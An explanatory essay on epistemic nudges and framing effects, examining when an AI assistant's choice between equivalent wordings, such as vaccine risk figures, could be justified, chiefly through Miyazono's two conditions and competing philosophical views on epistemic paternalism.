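# When an AI assistant may frame information to steer what users believe

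## What is an epistemic nudge, and how does a frame produce one?

An epistemic nudge influences what someone believes by changing how information reaches them, without changing the information itself. The idea applies to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude because they have to choose words for every fact they state. Often several wordings are equally accurate but leave users with different impressions. Designers then have to decide whether an assistant may choose the wording that leads more users to the right belief, or whether that is manipulation.

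The term "nudge" comes from behavioural economics, and the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised it in a 2008 book. They meant any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding an option or changing incentives much. The philosophers Piedrahita and Vermaire review the standard examples in *Nudging for judging that p* (2025). A cafeteria that puts salads at eye level sells more of them, though customers can still reach up for a brownie. An employer who enrols staff in a pension plan and lets them opt out ends up with more savers than one who waits for them to sign up, because many people stay with the default. A tax on brownies would reduce brownie sales too, but it isn't a nudge because it changes their price.

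A frame is one of several ways of wording the same facts, and it can change what people choose. The best-known demonstration comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Programme A would save 200 of them. Programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72 per cent chose A. Other students read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Most of these students chose the second programme. Saving 200 people out of 600 is the same outcome as losing 400, so the difference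 in choice came from the frame alone. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

The disease problem measures choices, however, and choices can change when beliefs don't. A student might see that the two descriptions match and still find it harder to accept 400 deaths. In *Nudging for Better Beliefs*, a post for general readers, Piedrahita and Vermaire give an example that more plausibly involves belief. A surgeon can tell a patient that ninety in a hundred people are alive five years after an operation, or that ten in a hundred are dead within five years. The first answer sounds cheerful and the second alarming. If the patient's decision depends on which one she hears, that is probably because she has formed a different view of how safe the operation is.

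### The vaccine example

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a vaccine is safe. The assistant can reply that 999 in 1,000 people have no severe side effects, or that 1 in 1,000 has them. These figures are illustrative, and real rates can be far lower. The BBC's *Covid vaccine* put severe allergic reactions to vaccines at about one person in 900,000.

Both wordings come from *Framing Messages for Vaccination Supporters* (Altay and Mercier, 2020), which reports seven online studies with 2,761 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some of the statements tested concerned side effects, and others gave the share of medical scientists who think vaccines are safe (90 per cent do, or 10 per cent do not). Altay and Mercier wanted to know which wordings ordinary supporters of vaccination would pass on to hesitant friends, so they tested each step this requires. According to the Communication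 Initiative's summary of the paper, two experiments tested how plausible people found the statements, one tested memory, two tested willingness to pass them on, and the last asked which statements people would use against someone who refuses to vaccinate.

Participants found the positive wordings more plausible and were much more willing to share them, but didn't remember them any better. Those who read positive wordings also felt more favorable toward vaccination afterwards. The plausibility ratings are the most relevant to belief, because "999 in 1,000 have none" and "1 in 1,000 has some" are either both true or both false, yet people found the first more plausible.

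Altay and Mercier also varied whether a statement seemed to argue for vaccination, separately from whether it named the good outcome or the bad one. For example, "Severe side effects are extremely rare" argues for the vaccine while naming the harm. Whether a statement seemed to argue for vaccination made little or no difference. An assistant that leads with the harm and then plays it down may therefore produce less of the effect than one that never puts the harm first, at least with readers like these.

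Everyone in the seven studies already favoured vaccination, so the results don't show how a doubtful user would respond to the cheerful wording, which they might well take as a sales pitch. The attitude measure is also limited, because a warmer attitude doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate estimate of risk. According to the Communication Initiative's account, Altay and Mercier want researchers to test frames case by case and not assume that a frame that helps on one measure will help on another.

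### Changing the evidence or changing the setting

Framing is one of several ways to try to improve what people believe. A judge, for example, may keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury for fear that jurors would give them too much weight. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with how people get or weigh information, without asking them, to improve their beliefs. Withholding facts is a strong form. In 2023, the philosopher Kengo Miyazono proposed a weaker form that leaves every fact available and changes only how it is presented. He thinks this is justifiable when it makes people more likely to form a true belief and no more likely to form an irrational one.

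Miyazono uses the difference between moving the brownies and taxing them to identify which interventions belong to the weaker form. He calls the opinions a person could form, together with the evidence available for each, the epistemic choice set. The epistemic choice architecture is the context in which the person judges those opinions, and it has no bearing on whether they are true. An epistemic nudge targets the architecture. Four things an assistant might do about the vaccine can be classified as follows.

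| What the assistant does | What changes for the user | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Says "999 in 1,000 have no severe side effects" and not "1 in 1,000 has some" | The wording of a figure the user gets either way | Setting: an epistemic nudge |
| Argues that the vaccine is safe, citing trial results | The user has grounds she lacked before | Evidence |
| Labels a post about vaccine deaths as disputed | The user learns that the post may be unreliable | Evidence |
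| Withholds the rare severe side effects | The user lacks facts that bear on the question | Evidence, and a limit on her freedom to inquire |

Miyazono calls interventions on the evidence side "epistemic incentives". He admits that the term can mislead, since nobody is offering a reward, and that it serves only to maintain the parallel with the tax.

Changing people's options and changing how those options look overlap slightly. Putting brownies on a high shelf makes them a little harder to get, which alters the options, and taking one dish off a menu changes how the remaining dishes look. Miyazono therefore classifies an intervention by its primary aim and treats its other effects as incidental. He also doesn't count it as a nudge when a search engine ranks information so low that people can hardly find it, because the effort of finding it is no longer negligible. By the same reasoning,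 an assistant goes beyond framing if it gives the reassuring figure about a treatment but mentions the side effects only after three follow-up questions.

Communication researchers use the word "framing" more broadly, which causes some confusion. *The Effect of Frames on COVID-19 Vaccine Resistance* separates equivalency framing, the positive or negative wording of the same information, from emphasis framing, which highlights some of the considerations relevant to a question. The two answers about 999 and 1 in 1,000 are equivalency frames. A news report that dwells on how well a vaccine works uses emphasis framing. Emphasis framing often affects which facts a person hears, and to that extent it falls on the evidence side of Miyazono's distinction.

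A nudge does not require good intentions. A manufacturer that picks the cheerful wording to sell more doses is nudging its customers, just as a public health agency would be if it used the same wording. The agency is also being paternalistic if its aim is to improve people's beliefs, but the manufacturer is not.

### Three definitions of a nudge to belief

Miyazono's distinction assumes that we can tell what is relevant to a belief from what is only setting. Other philosophers have tried to define the nudge more exactly, but no definition is generally accepted. Most of the discussion starts from a definition of behavioural nudges that Yashar Saghai proposed in 2013. On his definition, A nudges B when A makes B more likely to take some action, mainly by triggering "shallow" mental processes (quick, low-effort ones that are not fully deliberate), while B keeps all her options and can easily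 resist.

Piedrahita and Vermaire tried to apply this definition to belief and found that it fits poorly. If a nudge is any influence of this kind that results in a belief, then a diner steered towards the vegetable dish has also been nudged into believing that she picked it, even though she formed that belief in the ordinary way, by looking at her plate. The clauses about options and resistance are also a poor fit, because people do not choose beliefs from a set of options, and overwhelming evidence can make a belief irresistible without coercing anyone. Trimmed to avoid both problems, the definition is that A nudges B to a belief when A makes that belief more likely, mainly by triggering shallow processes that produce it directly.

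In their counterexample, you are talking with a friend and casually take your new phone out of your pocket, and she comes to believe that you own one. Believing what one sees is among the quickest and least deliberate mental processes, so on the trimmed definition you have nudged her, even though you have only shown her excellent evidence. This would be awkward for assistants, because users presumably take in many short factual replies just as quickly, and all of those replies would count as nudges regardless of their wording.

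Thomas Grundmann, in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, keeps the requirement that a nudge work through shallow processes and adds two restrictions. The influence must preserve the facts as the person represents them and her rational control, meaning her ability to revise the belief when further evidence comes in. The second restriction excludes brainwashing. The first can be read as excluding the phone example, because your friend now represents a fact that she did not represent before. Grundmann applies the definition only to intentional nudges that bypass deliberation altogether, so he sets aside devices like calorie labels, which give people information.

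Piedrahita and Vermaire object that on this reading the first restriction excludes too much, because almost any intervention adds some new fact. For example, a cinema that sells a small popcorn for $4 and a large one for $7 might add a medium at $6.50 to make the large look like good value. This is a textbook nudge, yet customers also learn that there is a medium size. Similarly, when a campaign hires a much-loved actor to read its advertisement, viewers learn that he agreed to appear, and the campaign is counting on them to notice.

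Their own definition drops the psychology. A nudges B to a belief (or to doubt, or to a degree of confidence) when three things hold:

- A makes that state more likely by intervening in B's circumstances.
- B keeps rational control over it.
- The effect is not explained by the rational force of the intervention.

Under the third clause, the phone is not a nudge, because it moves your friend by being good evidence. The actor's appearance is also some evidence, since a decent man might not lend his voice to a lie. But it is easy to find a weak reason for almost anything, and the campaign is meant to have a much larger effect than this one warrants. For example, if the actor's presence justifies raising a viewer's credence (her confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.50 to 0.52, but it actually rises to 0.70, the extra 0.18 makes the advertisement a nudge.

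The definitions classify the vaccine answers differently. Under the trimmed version of Saghai's definition, either answer is a nudge if it works quickly. Under Grundmann's, deliberately choosing the reassuring wording is a nudge, because the figure stays the same and the user can still change her mind. Under Piedrahita and Vermaire's, it depends on how much information the choice of wording itself gives the user, which is disputed. If assistants said "999 in 1,000" only about vaccines they had good grounds to think safe, a user who grew somewhat more confident on hearing it would be responding to evidence. A frame that worked entirely by conveying evidence would not be an epistemic nudge in Miyazono's sense either.

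This last definition gives the most plausible results for the phone and the actor, and it picks out the cases that worry people, in which someone changes their opinion more than they have reason to. It is also the hardest to apply, because the text of an answer and the speed of the user's reaction aren't enough to show whether a nudge took place. One also has to know how much the user's opinion should have changed.

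Miyazono calls any nudge aimed at belief "epistemic", whether its results are good or bad. Grundmann calls this general category "doxastic" and uses "epistemic" only for nudges that produce justified belief or knowledge.

Miyazono and Grundmann both consider only intentional nudges, while Piedrahita and Vermaire include unintentional ones because people often influence one another without meaning to. This disagreement matters more for AI assistants than for cafeterias. An assistant may say "999 in 1,000" because its developer wanted to reassure users, or only because that phrasing was common in its training text. In the second case, it is unclear whose intention could make the answer a nudge in the narrower sense, but the answer may affect the user's beliefs just as much.

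## Which two conditions would justify an epistemic nudge?

Miyazono proposes his two conditions to answer an objection he calls the irrationality problem. Many nudges, including pension defaults and reassuring vaccine figures, work through a bias. Suppose Ken, a character in Miyazono's examples, hears that 999 in 1,000 people have no severe side effects and concludes that the vaccine is safe. If he had heard instead that 1 in 1,000 people do, he would have doubted its safety. Ken's belief therefore depends partly on wording that has no bearing on whether the vaccine is safe, which seems to be a defect even if the belief is true.

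Defenders of ordinary nudges can concede that a nudge may lead people to act for poor reasons. If Ken saves for his pension out of inertia, his reason is poor, but he will have money when he retires, and that may easily outweigh the flaw. Miyazono thinks the same concession is far more damaging when the nudge targets belief. Someone who nudges people to give them better beliefs can hardly dismiss the objection that those beliefs are defective.

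Withholding facts, the stronger form of paternalism, even seems better than nudging. Miyazono imagines a second person, Naomi, who never learns about the rare side effects because someone withholds that information from her. She has less evidence than Ken, but she can reason well from what she has or decide that she doesn't know enough to judge.

Miyazono's argument concerns nudges that exploit a bias. The problem does not arise for interventions that block a bias or simply inform people, such as a clear summary of what a credit card costs.

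He judges rationality by the rules of logic and mathematics, which philosophers call the standard picture. By those rules, the two vaccine statements give the same probability of harm, 0.001, so a person who draws different conclusions from them has made a mistake. He sets aside the view of some psychologists that rationality depends on how well a habit of thought serves people in their surroundings. Pang (2024), in *Epistemic Paternalism and Political Normative Epistemology*, objects that by rationality epistemologists usually mean believing what the evidence supports. Both statements give the same evidence that the vaccine is largely safe, so by this standard Ken's belief is rational, and the doubt he would have felt after the alarming wording is the mistake. The choice of standard therefore affects how many beliefs count as irrational, and so whether a given nudge is justified.

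### The conditions and what they claim

According to Miyazono, a nudge N aimed at a person X is justifiable if it meets both of these:

- **Veridicality Condition:** X is more likely to form a true belief with N than without it.
- **Not-More-Irrationality Condition:** X is not more likely to form an irrational belief with N than without it.

In symbols, where P stands for probability:

- P(true belief | nudge) > P(true belief | no nudge)
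- P(irrational belief | nudge) ≤ P(irrational belief | no nudge)

Each line compares the same person in two situations, because people who happened to receive different answers may have differed from the start. For example, users who phrase a question trustingly may get more cheerful replies. The two lines also have different signs, so a nudge that leaves the chance of a true belief unchanged fails the Veridicality Condition, while one that leaves the chance of an irrational belief unchanged meets the Not-More-Irrationality Condition.

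According to Miyazono, a nudge that exploits a bias can still meet the second inequality, because Ken would have heard the figure in some wording anyway. If every available wording would have swayed him, his belief is no more irrational with the nudge than without it. This argument depends heavily on what "without the nudge" means.

Miyazono presents the conditions as jointly sufficient but does not say they are necessary, so a nudge that fails one of them could still be defensible on other grounds. He says the existing evidence is consistent with the idea that some nudges like the reassuring vaccine frame meet both conditions, but he does not claim that this frame does. It may have no effect, or may produce beliefs that are no more likely to be true. He also thinks researchers still need to find out whether it works outside experiments and whether its effect lasts.

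Even the claim that the two conditions are sufficient needs a qualification. Miyazono considers the objection that a nudge might meet both and still be a poor choice if withholding information about the side effects would lead people to the same true belief by rational means. He answers that withholding facts restricts people's freedom to inquire and might feed conspiracy theories, so it may not produce as many true beliefs. He adds that Naomi's beliefs are unlikely to be free of framing either, because the information she does receive must also be worded in some way.

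Both answers dispute that withholding is better, but neither shows that a nudge would still be justifiable if something clearly better were available. Suppose an assistant could explain the risk in two sentences, with the same gain in true beliefs and fewer irrational ones. A reassuring frame would still meet both conditions, but that would be a weak reason to use it. The conditions are more plausible as a test for nudges that have no obviously better alternative.

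### Why neither condition is enough alone

Miyazono uses anchoring to show that producing more true beliefs is not enough to justify a nudge. In anchoring, people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even an arbitrary one. Some people overestimate how many accidents vaccinations have caused, and showing them a random low number before they answer might bring their estimates closer to the truth. In an invented example, if the true number were 20 and people typically guessed 200, seeing the number 5 first might lower the typical guess to 60.

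If anchoring works this way, showing people a random number meets the Veridicality Condition. But it fails the Not-More-Irrationality Condition, because it adds an irrational influence on their estimates that was easy to avoid by not showing the number. Miyazono concedes that the example is not conclusive, because people may always have some number in mind when they estimate.

His other case is the reverse, where the nudge changes an unavoidable feature of the setting that has little effect on judgement. He doesn't name such a feature, but a typeface would qualify, since every written answer has one. If no typeface makes readers any more or less likely to believe what they read, then choosing one over another adds no irrationality, so nothing counts against it, but it also doesn't make anyone's beliefs more accurate.

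Economists can easily approve a change that benefits some people and harms nobody, because they don't have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Similarly, a nudge that meets both conditions makes people's beliefs more accurate without making them less rational, so Miyazono doesn't have to weigh truth against rationality, as he would in the anchoring case. This helps explain why he claims only that the conditions are sufficient. A large gain in truth might be worth a small loss in rationality, but the conditions don't cover such cases. They also don't cover a nudge that makes people more rational without making them right more often, which is plainly an improvement but fails the Veridicality Condition.

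Jackson (2021), in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, describes veritism as the view that believing truths and avoiding errors is the only epistemic good valuable for its own sake. Rationality, understanding and even knowledge are then valuable only as means. A strict veritist would not object to the random low number if it made estimates more accurate, and so would drop the Not-More-Irrationality Condition. Miyazono agrees that the Veridicality Condition would be sufficient for a strict veritist, but he keeps the other condition because he wants a justification that people can accept without first accepting veritism.

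A veritist would still have a practical reason to care about irrationality, because people who learn to rely on irrelevant numbers will probably make mistakes elsewhere. But for a veritist this matters only because it leads to false beliefs, which a veritist would count directly.

The Veridicality Condition has the opposite difficulty, because it leaves out goods that non-veritists value. In *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One’s Own Good*, Croce (2020) describes a teacher who withholds the answer to a geometry problem so that a student can work it out. For the next hour the student is less likely to have the right answer, but she may understand the geometry better. Pang accepts something like the Veridicality Condition only if epistemic success covers more than true belief. An assistant that tutors students by giving hints would often face the same conflict.

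### A worked example

This example uses invented figures and doesn't address how to establish which beliefs are true and which are irrational. Two groups of 100 similar users ask whether a vaccine is safe. One group gets the negative frame, as the comparison, and the other gets the positive frame.

| Answer | True beliefs | Irrational beliefs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative frame | 55 | 40 | Comparison case |
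| Positive frame, first version | 70 | 40 | Meets both conditions |
| Positive frame, second version | 70 | 50 | Fails the Not-More-Irrationality Condition |

In the first version, the chance of a true belief rises from 0.55 to 0.70 and the chance of an irrational belief stays at 0.40, so the nudge passes. In the second version, the gain in true beliefs is the same, but the chance of an irrational belief rises to 0.50, so the nudge fails. Miyazono's argument then no longer supports using the frame, though this doesn't prove that using it would be wrong. A defender would have to explain why 15 more true beliefs per 100 are worth 10 more irrational ones.

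The two columns overlap because a belief can be both true and irrational. In the first version, 70 of the 100 users hold true beliefs and 40 hold irrational ones, so at least 10 hold a belief that is both. The conditions do not limit this overlap, so a nudge could meet them while reducing the number of users whose belief is both true and rational. Suppose that under the negative frame all 55 true beliefs were rational and all 40 irrational beliefs were false. Under the positive frame, all 40 irrational beliefs might be among the 70 true ones, leaving 30 users with a true and rational belief, down from 55. Anyone who cares about both truth and rationality would presumably want people's beliefs to have both, and would need to count the combinations as well as the totals.

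### What the wording leaves open

Miyazono states the conditions for a single person, X, but a developer usually chooses a style of answer for many users at once. A change that helps the group can harm some of its members. The rise from 55 true beliefs to 70 could happen because 35 users who would have been wrong are now right, while 20 who would have been right are now wrong, perhaps because they took the cheerful wording for a sales pitch. The Veridicality Condition holds for a user drawn at random from the group but fails for each of those 20. If an assistant could recognise them in advance, Miyazono's conditions would not justify using the positive frame with them.

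Users who form no belief also complicate the Veridicality Condition. Suppose, again with invented figures, that under the negative frame 55 users form a true belief, 5 form a false one and 40 remain undecided, while under the positive frame 70 form a true belief and 30 a false one. The nudge meets the condition as stated, because it raises the chance of forming a true belief. But Miyazono also describes the condition as requiring nudged beliefs to be more likely to be true than non-nudged ones. The nudge fails that version, because the share of beliefs that are true falls from about 92 per cent (55 of 60) to 70 per cent. This matters in practice because a confident, reassuring tone may well lead undecided users to form beliefs, some true and some false. Veritists who value avoiding error as well as finding truth have reason to count the 25 additional false beliefs too.

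The conditions are also stated in terms of belief, which a person either has or lacks, rather than credence, which comes in degrees. Suppose that believing a claim means being more than half sure of it, and that a user's credence that the vaccine is safe rises from 0.70 to 0.95. She believed the truth before and still does, so the conditions, including the Veridicality Condition, register no change. But if her evidence supports a credence of 0.80, she is now closer to the truth, since the claim is true, and further from what her evidence warrants. A version of the conditions stated in credences might therefore count this as a gain in truth and a loss in rationality.

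It is equally unclear which beliefs to count. A user who hears the positive frame may correctly conclude that the vaccine is safe but also come to think that severe side effects affect one person in 100,000, when the answer gave a rate of one in 1,000. Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, argues that this problem is general. What a person should believe depends on all her evidence, and the pieces interact, so an intervention that corrects one belief can distort her reasoning about something else. Joshi concludes that a would-be paternalist has to know far more than is usually possible. He is criticizing epistemic paternalism in general, and a frame that leaves the evidence unchanged may do less damage than withholding facts. Even so, a user reassured about one vaccine could easily carry that confidence over to a medicine with a worse record.

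Finally, the conditions set no minimum increase in true beliefs and allow no increase in irrational ones. A rise from 55.0 to 55.1 true beliefs per 100 users would satisfy the Veridicality Condition, while one more irrational belief per 100 would violate the other condition. Miyazono doesn't need to set a margin for his philosophical purpose, but a developer using the conditions would have to choose one.

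### The older conditions of Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij

Philosophers had proposed conditions for epistemic paternalism before Miyazono, mostly with withheld evidence in mind. The discussion began with a 1991 article by Alvin Goldman, which Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Value*, called the only substantive treatment of the subject in epistemology up to then. Goldman started with American juries. He wrote that the people who made the rules of evidence often wish to "protect jurors in their search for truth" (quoted in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*). He also found epistemic paternalism in school curricula, the regulation of advertising and news coverage.

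According to Jackson, Goldman's principle is that someone who controls the evidence on a question sometimes need not share all of it, if withholding some makes the other person more likely to believe the truth. This is close to the Veridicality Condition, but it applies to evidence instead of wording and has no separate requirement about rationality. Goldman also thought it mattered who was in control, how much power they had and what rights citizens kept.

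In a 2013 book, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended a broader epistemic paternalism and gave two conditions that he too regarded as jointly sufficient. The first requires evidence that the interference is very likely to leave people epistemically better off. As Pang notes, he words it so that everyone affected should benefit, though he seems to apply it more narrowly. The second, the alignment condition, requires that reasons unrelated to the quality of beliefs, such as health, justice or liberty, either favour the interference too or be neutral. He preferred this to weighing the gains against the harms because nobody knows how to measure an improvement in belief and a loss of liberty on the same scale.

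| | Goldman | Ahlstrom-Vij | Miyazono |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | Withholding evidence from a jury | Limiting what people can find out | Choosing a frame |
| Gain required | The person is more likely to believe the truth | Good evidence that those affected will be epistemically better off | The person is more likely to form a true belief |
| Limit on irrational beliefs | None stated separately | None stated separately | No increase |
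| Other values | Power, scope of control, citizens' rights | Must favour the interference or be neutral | Not part of the conditions |

Ahlstrom-Vij's demand for evidence adds something missing from Miyazono's conditions. The Veridicality Condition concerns what actually happens to the person's beliefs, regardless of what the nudger knew. A developer who picked the positive frame on a hunch would satisfy it if they turned out to be right about the vaccine and the users. Most people would want more than luck from someone who sets out to change what others believe. Ahlstrom-Vij's wording about everyone affected would also rule out a nudge that leads 35 users to gain a true belief and 20 to lose one.

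The alignment condition has faced stronger objections. In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* (2018), the philosopher Emma Bullock tested it on the case of Daphne, who took a genetic test because her children might be at risk of Tay-Sachs disease, a severe inherited illness. Now pregnant, Daphne no longer wants the result, and she grows more anxious as she prepares for the worst. Her doctor knows that the test came back clear. Telling her would override her wishes, and because that counts against telling her to some degree, the alignment condition forbids it. Bullock thinks the benefits of telling her most likely outweigh that harm.

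Bullock adds that the difficulty affects every interference with a competent adult, because each one intrudes on what she calls personal sovereignty, a person's claim to decide matters that mainly affect them. There will therefore always be some reason against interfering, so the reasons will never fully align. She concludes that epistemic paternalists have to go back to weighing those reasons, though this is difficult. Miyazono's conditions avoid the weighing only because they leave out other values, so a nudge that meets them is good for someone's beliefs but may still be wrong overall.

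### Is epistemic paternalism a separate thing at all?

Bullock also has a more basic worry about any attempt to justify interference by its effect on people's beliefs. She asks why better beliefs are valuable. If they are valuable because they contribute to a person's wellbeing, she argues, then epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, and there is no more reason to give it its own theory than to have a theory of dental-health paternalism.

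The collapse has an unwelcome consequence, because people can be better off with false beliefs. Bullock gives the examples of officials who exaggerate the dangers of drugs, doctors who prescribe placebos and people who are happier for having too high an opinion of themselves. If wellbeing justifies the interference, it also justifies deceiving people whenever that does them more good than the truth would. A developer who chose the reassuring vaccine frame only to get users vaccinated would have the same motive to overstate the vaccine's safety if the frame did not work.

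The other answer is that true beliefs are valuable in their own right. Bullock replies with a case in which someone plays you physics lectures while you sleep, so that you absorb quantum mechanics without realizing it. You have no interest in the subject, and it will make no difference to your life. You end up with more true beliefs, yet it seems clear that nobody should do this to you. The gain in knowledge is too slight to outweigh the intrusion.

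Miyazono does not try to resolve the dilemma, which he regards as a problem for epistemic paternalism in general, but he relies on the distinction it threatens. Someone might defend the random low number because it gets people vaccinated, and he replies that this would be ordinary paternalism, not a defence of the nudge as a way to improve beliefs. His conditions mention only truth and rationality, so they suit the view that better beliefs matter in their own right. That view has to explain what is wrong with the physics lectures. The lectures supply new information, so they are not an epistemic nudge in his sense, and his conditions do not justify them. But they raise the question of how much a gain in true beliefs can excuse, which applies to nudges too.

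Pang answers the charge of collapse by arguing that true beliefs are part of a flourishing life and not just a means to one, so they could contribute to wellbeing and still be a distinct kind of good. This is plausible, but Bullock had already considered that better beliefs might be a component of wellbeing, and she thinks the collapse follows anyway. If true belief is one component among several, the others can still outweigh it, and the placebo remains a problem.

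Croce responds to the charge of intrusion by arguing that Bullock's notion of sovereignty is too narrow, because autonomy also involves being able to reason well and choose for oneself. His example is Sarah, who grew up in a village where everyone believes that the CIA was behind several famous crimes. She has asked her friend Mary not to discuss the subject, but Mary invites her to dinner and shows her the counterevidence, along with articles on how closed communities keep such beliefs alive. Croce considers this justified even if it makes Sarah unhappy, because it leaves her better able to run her own life. He can still condemn the physics lectures, because they don't have that effect.

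Croce's account fits Sarah's case but does little to justify framing. Mary gives Sarah evidence and helps her understand how she was misled, whereas Ken hears a reassuring figure and gets no better at judging risks. A reply that taught him to turn "999 in 1,000 unharmed" into "1 in 1,000 harmed" might qualify, but it would do so by informing him, not by exploiting the framing effect.

Jackson shares some of Bullock's doubts. She points out that people rarely interfere with others' beliefs for the sake of the beliefs alone. A judge who withholds evidence mostly wants the guilty convicted and the innocent freed, and might well withhold evidence to give the jury false beliefs if those led to better verdicts. Developers of assistants presumably have mixed motives too. Miyazono's two inequalities don't depend on motive, so they can't be used to tell a developer who wants users to have accurate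 beliefs from one who wants satisfied customers.

Jackson nevertheless thinks nudges are an exception that Bullock overlooked. Anyone who presents several pieces of information has to put one first, and the order affects what people conclude, so the presenter may as well choose the order that best helps the audience understand. By contrast, someone who plays lectures to a sleeper could have left her alone. An assistant asked about a vaccine cannot answer without choosing words, and the user has at least invited an answer. If every available wording would influence the user, picking the one most likely to leave them with a true belief deprives them of little that another wording would have preserved. The argument is weaker if the assistant could have used a wording that influenced them less.

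## What should the nudge be compared with, if every answer has a frame?

Both of Miyazono's conditions compare what a person believes with the nudge to what they would have believed without it. In a cafeteria, the meaning of "without" is fairly clear, because the brownies could have stayed where they were. It is much less clear for an assistant asked about a vaccine, because every answer has to be worded somehow. The alternative could be an alarming answer, a balanced one or no answer. A frame may look justified compared with one of these but not with another.

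### Is framing inevitable?

Cass Sunstein has defended nudges partly by arguing that many of them are unavoidable. In 2018 he argued that a government will nudge people if it has offices and websites for them to use, or if it provides any information. Contract law also nudges, because it has to settle what happens when the parties do nothing. If that is right, it makes little sense to object to nudging in general, and the practical question is which nudge to use. Sunstein accepts, though, that some nudging is optional.

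Philosophers including Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) and Kalle Grill (2014) object to this argument because, although people always choose in some context, nobody has to arrange that context to influence them. A manager has to put the salads somewhere, but can do so without thinking about what customers will eat. Similarly, an assistant has to use some wording, but its developer doesn't have to select that wording for its effect on users' opinions.

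Miyazono replies that this is largely irrelevant for his purposes. The Not-More-Irrationality Condition concerns Ken's belief, and a frame that a clerk wrote without thinking can sway Ken as much as one that a health official chose to reassure him. The condition depends on whether the bias is present in both situations. Miyazono argues that if an influence is inevitable, a nudge that uses it will probably meet the condition, but he doesn't say that every nudge is inevitable.

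This is a good reply about irrationality, though intention may still matter to whether the influence is manipulative. Every answer has a wording, but it is more doubtful that every wording sways the reader. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, reviewed psychological studies in which framing effects tended to disappear when people gave a reason for their decision. Even brief thought made the effects less likely. In one study, the disease problem produced the usual effect when the experimenters introduced it as medical research and no effect when they introduced it as statistical research.

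Druckman also gave students the disease problem with party labels attached to the programmes. Without labels, 68 per cent chose the safe programme when they read about lives saved and 24 per cent when they read about deaths, a gap of 44 points. When the safe programme carried the name of the student's own party and the risky one that of the opposing party, the figures were 74 and 59 per cent, a gap of 15 points. Each group had only 50 to 65 students, and the experiment measured choices, not beliefs. Still, the results suggest that the strength of a frame depends heavily on what other information the reader has. An assistant might therefore reduce the effect of its wording by naming the health authorities that recommend a vaccine, but this would rely on the user's trust in those authorities. Druckman raises a similar worry that party labels may only replace one kind of poor judgement with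 another.

### When both groups score alike by construction

Miyazono doubts that a neutral frame, if there is one, would free Ken from the framing effect. Ken would still have judged differently had the answer used another frame, so he would be sensitive to framing in a counterfactual sense. Miyazono acknowledges that one can dispute whether this is the right sense of being subject to the effect, but he doesn't discuss what that would mean for his second condition.

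Suppose a belief counts as irrational whenever another wording would have changed it. In an invented group of 100 users, 55 would believe that the vaccine is safe under either wording, 30 would doubt it under either, and 15 would believe it only under the positive one. The positive wording then produces 70 true beliefs and the negative wording 55. But 15 beliefs count as irrational under either wording, because the same 15 people would have believed something different if they had read the other answer. The test detects a trait that these users have whichever answer they read.

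The two sides of the second inequality are therefore equal by construction, so no choice between the two frames could violate it. The earlier example in which irrational beliefs rose from 40 to 50 per 100 could not occur. A cigarette company's most flattering wording would meet the condition, as would a health agency's, and only the Veridicality Condition would count against it. An answer that gave both wordings would also not count as reducing the bias, because the 15 users would still have reacted to a single wording if they had seen one.

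Applied strictly, the counterfactual test permits even the random low number in Miyazono's anchoring example. Someone who saw no number would have guessed differently if she had seen one, so she is already sensitive to anchors, and showing her one does not make her more sensitive. Miyazono wants that nudge to fail if the anchor is avoidable, so he needs to test instead whether a bias actually affected the belief. The second condition then excludes biases that the nudger could have left out. But the same test has to apply to frames. If some answer would have swayed Ken less, then part of the influence on him was avoidable, and it does matter whether a neutral frame exists.

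Even this test can't distinguish a slightly distorting frame from a badly distorting one when both have some effect. A graded notion of irrationality could, by measuring how far a user's credence is from what her evidence supports. The result would then depend on how the frame affects people's beliefs, as one would expect of a condition about irrationality. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.80 that the vaccine is safe. If users end up at 0.88 after the positive frame and at 0.60 after the negative one, the errors are 0.08 and 0.20, so the positive frame leaves them more rational. If they end up at 0.97 and 0.75, the errors are 0.17 and 0.05, and the positive frame fails the condition.

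The drawback is that Miyazono's standard of rationality is too weak to support a graded condition. Logic and mathematics require Ken to hold the same credence after both wordings, since both describe the same risk, but they don't determine what that credence should be. If his credence would be 0.88 after one answer and 0.60 after the other, we can tell that the two are inconsistent, but not which is further from the credence he should have. That comparison requires a standard based on evidence, such as the one Pang favours.

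### Does a neutral frame exist?

The obvious comparison is with an answer that gives both wordings, such as "999 in 1,000 people have no severe side effects, and 1 in 1,000 does." Druckman (2001) tried this with the disease problem in *Evaluating framing effects*. Some respondents read the version about survival, some read the version about mortality, and some read both. The difference between the first two groups was about as large as in Tversky and Kahneman's original study. Druckman argued that the group that read both versions should be the baseline, because its answers show what people prefer when no single frame is affecting them.

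A baseline from people who read both wordings can show how much each wording shifts choices, which a comparison of the two frames alone can't. Suppose that 70 per cent of people choose the safe programme after the survival wording and 30 per cent after the mortality wording. These invented figures differ by 40 points, but they don't show which wording is responsible. If 65 per cent choose the safe programme after reading both, the mortality wording accounts for most of the gap. If only 35 per cent do, the survival wording does.

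This reasoning assumes that the two wordings cancel out when they appear together, and they may not. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, participants chose between medical treatments after reading the chances of survival, the chances of death, or both. Those who read both leaned towards surgery, as did those who read only the chances of survival. The choices alone are compatible with two explanations. The mortality figures may have distorted people's choices when they appeared alone, in which case the two-sided answer corrected the problem. Or the survival figures may have dominated even when both were shown, in which case the two-sided answer was itself slanted.

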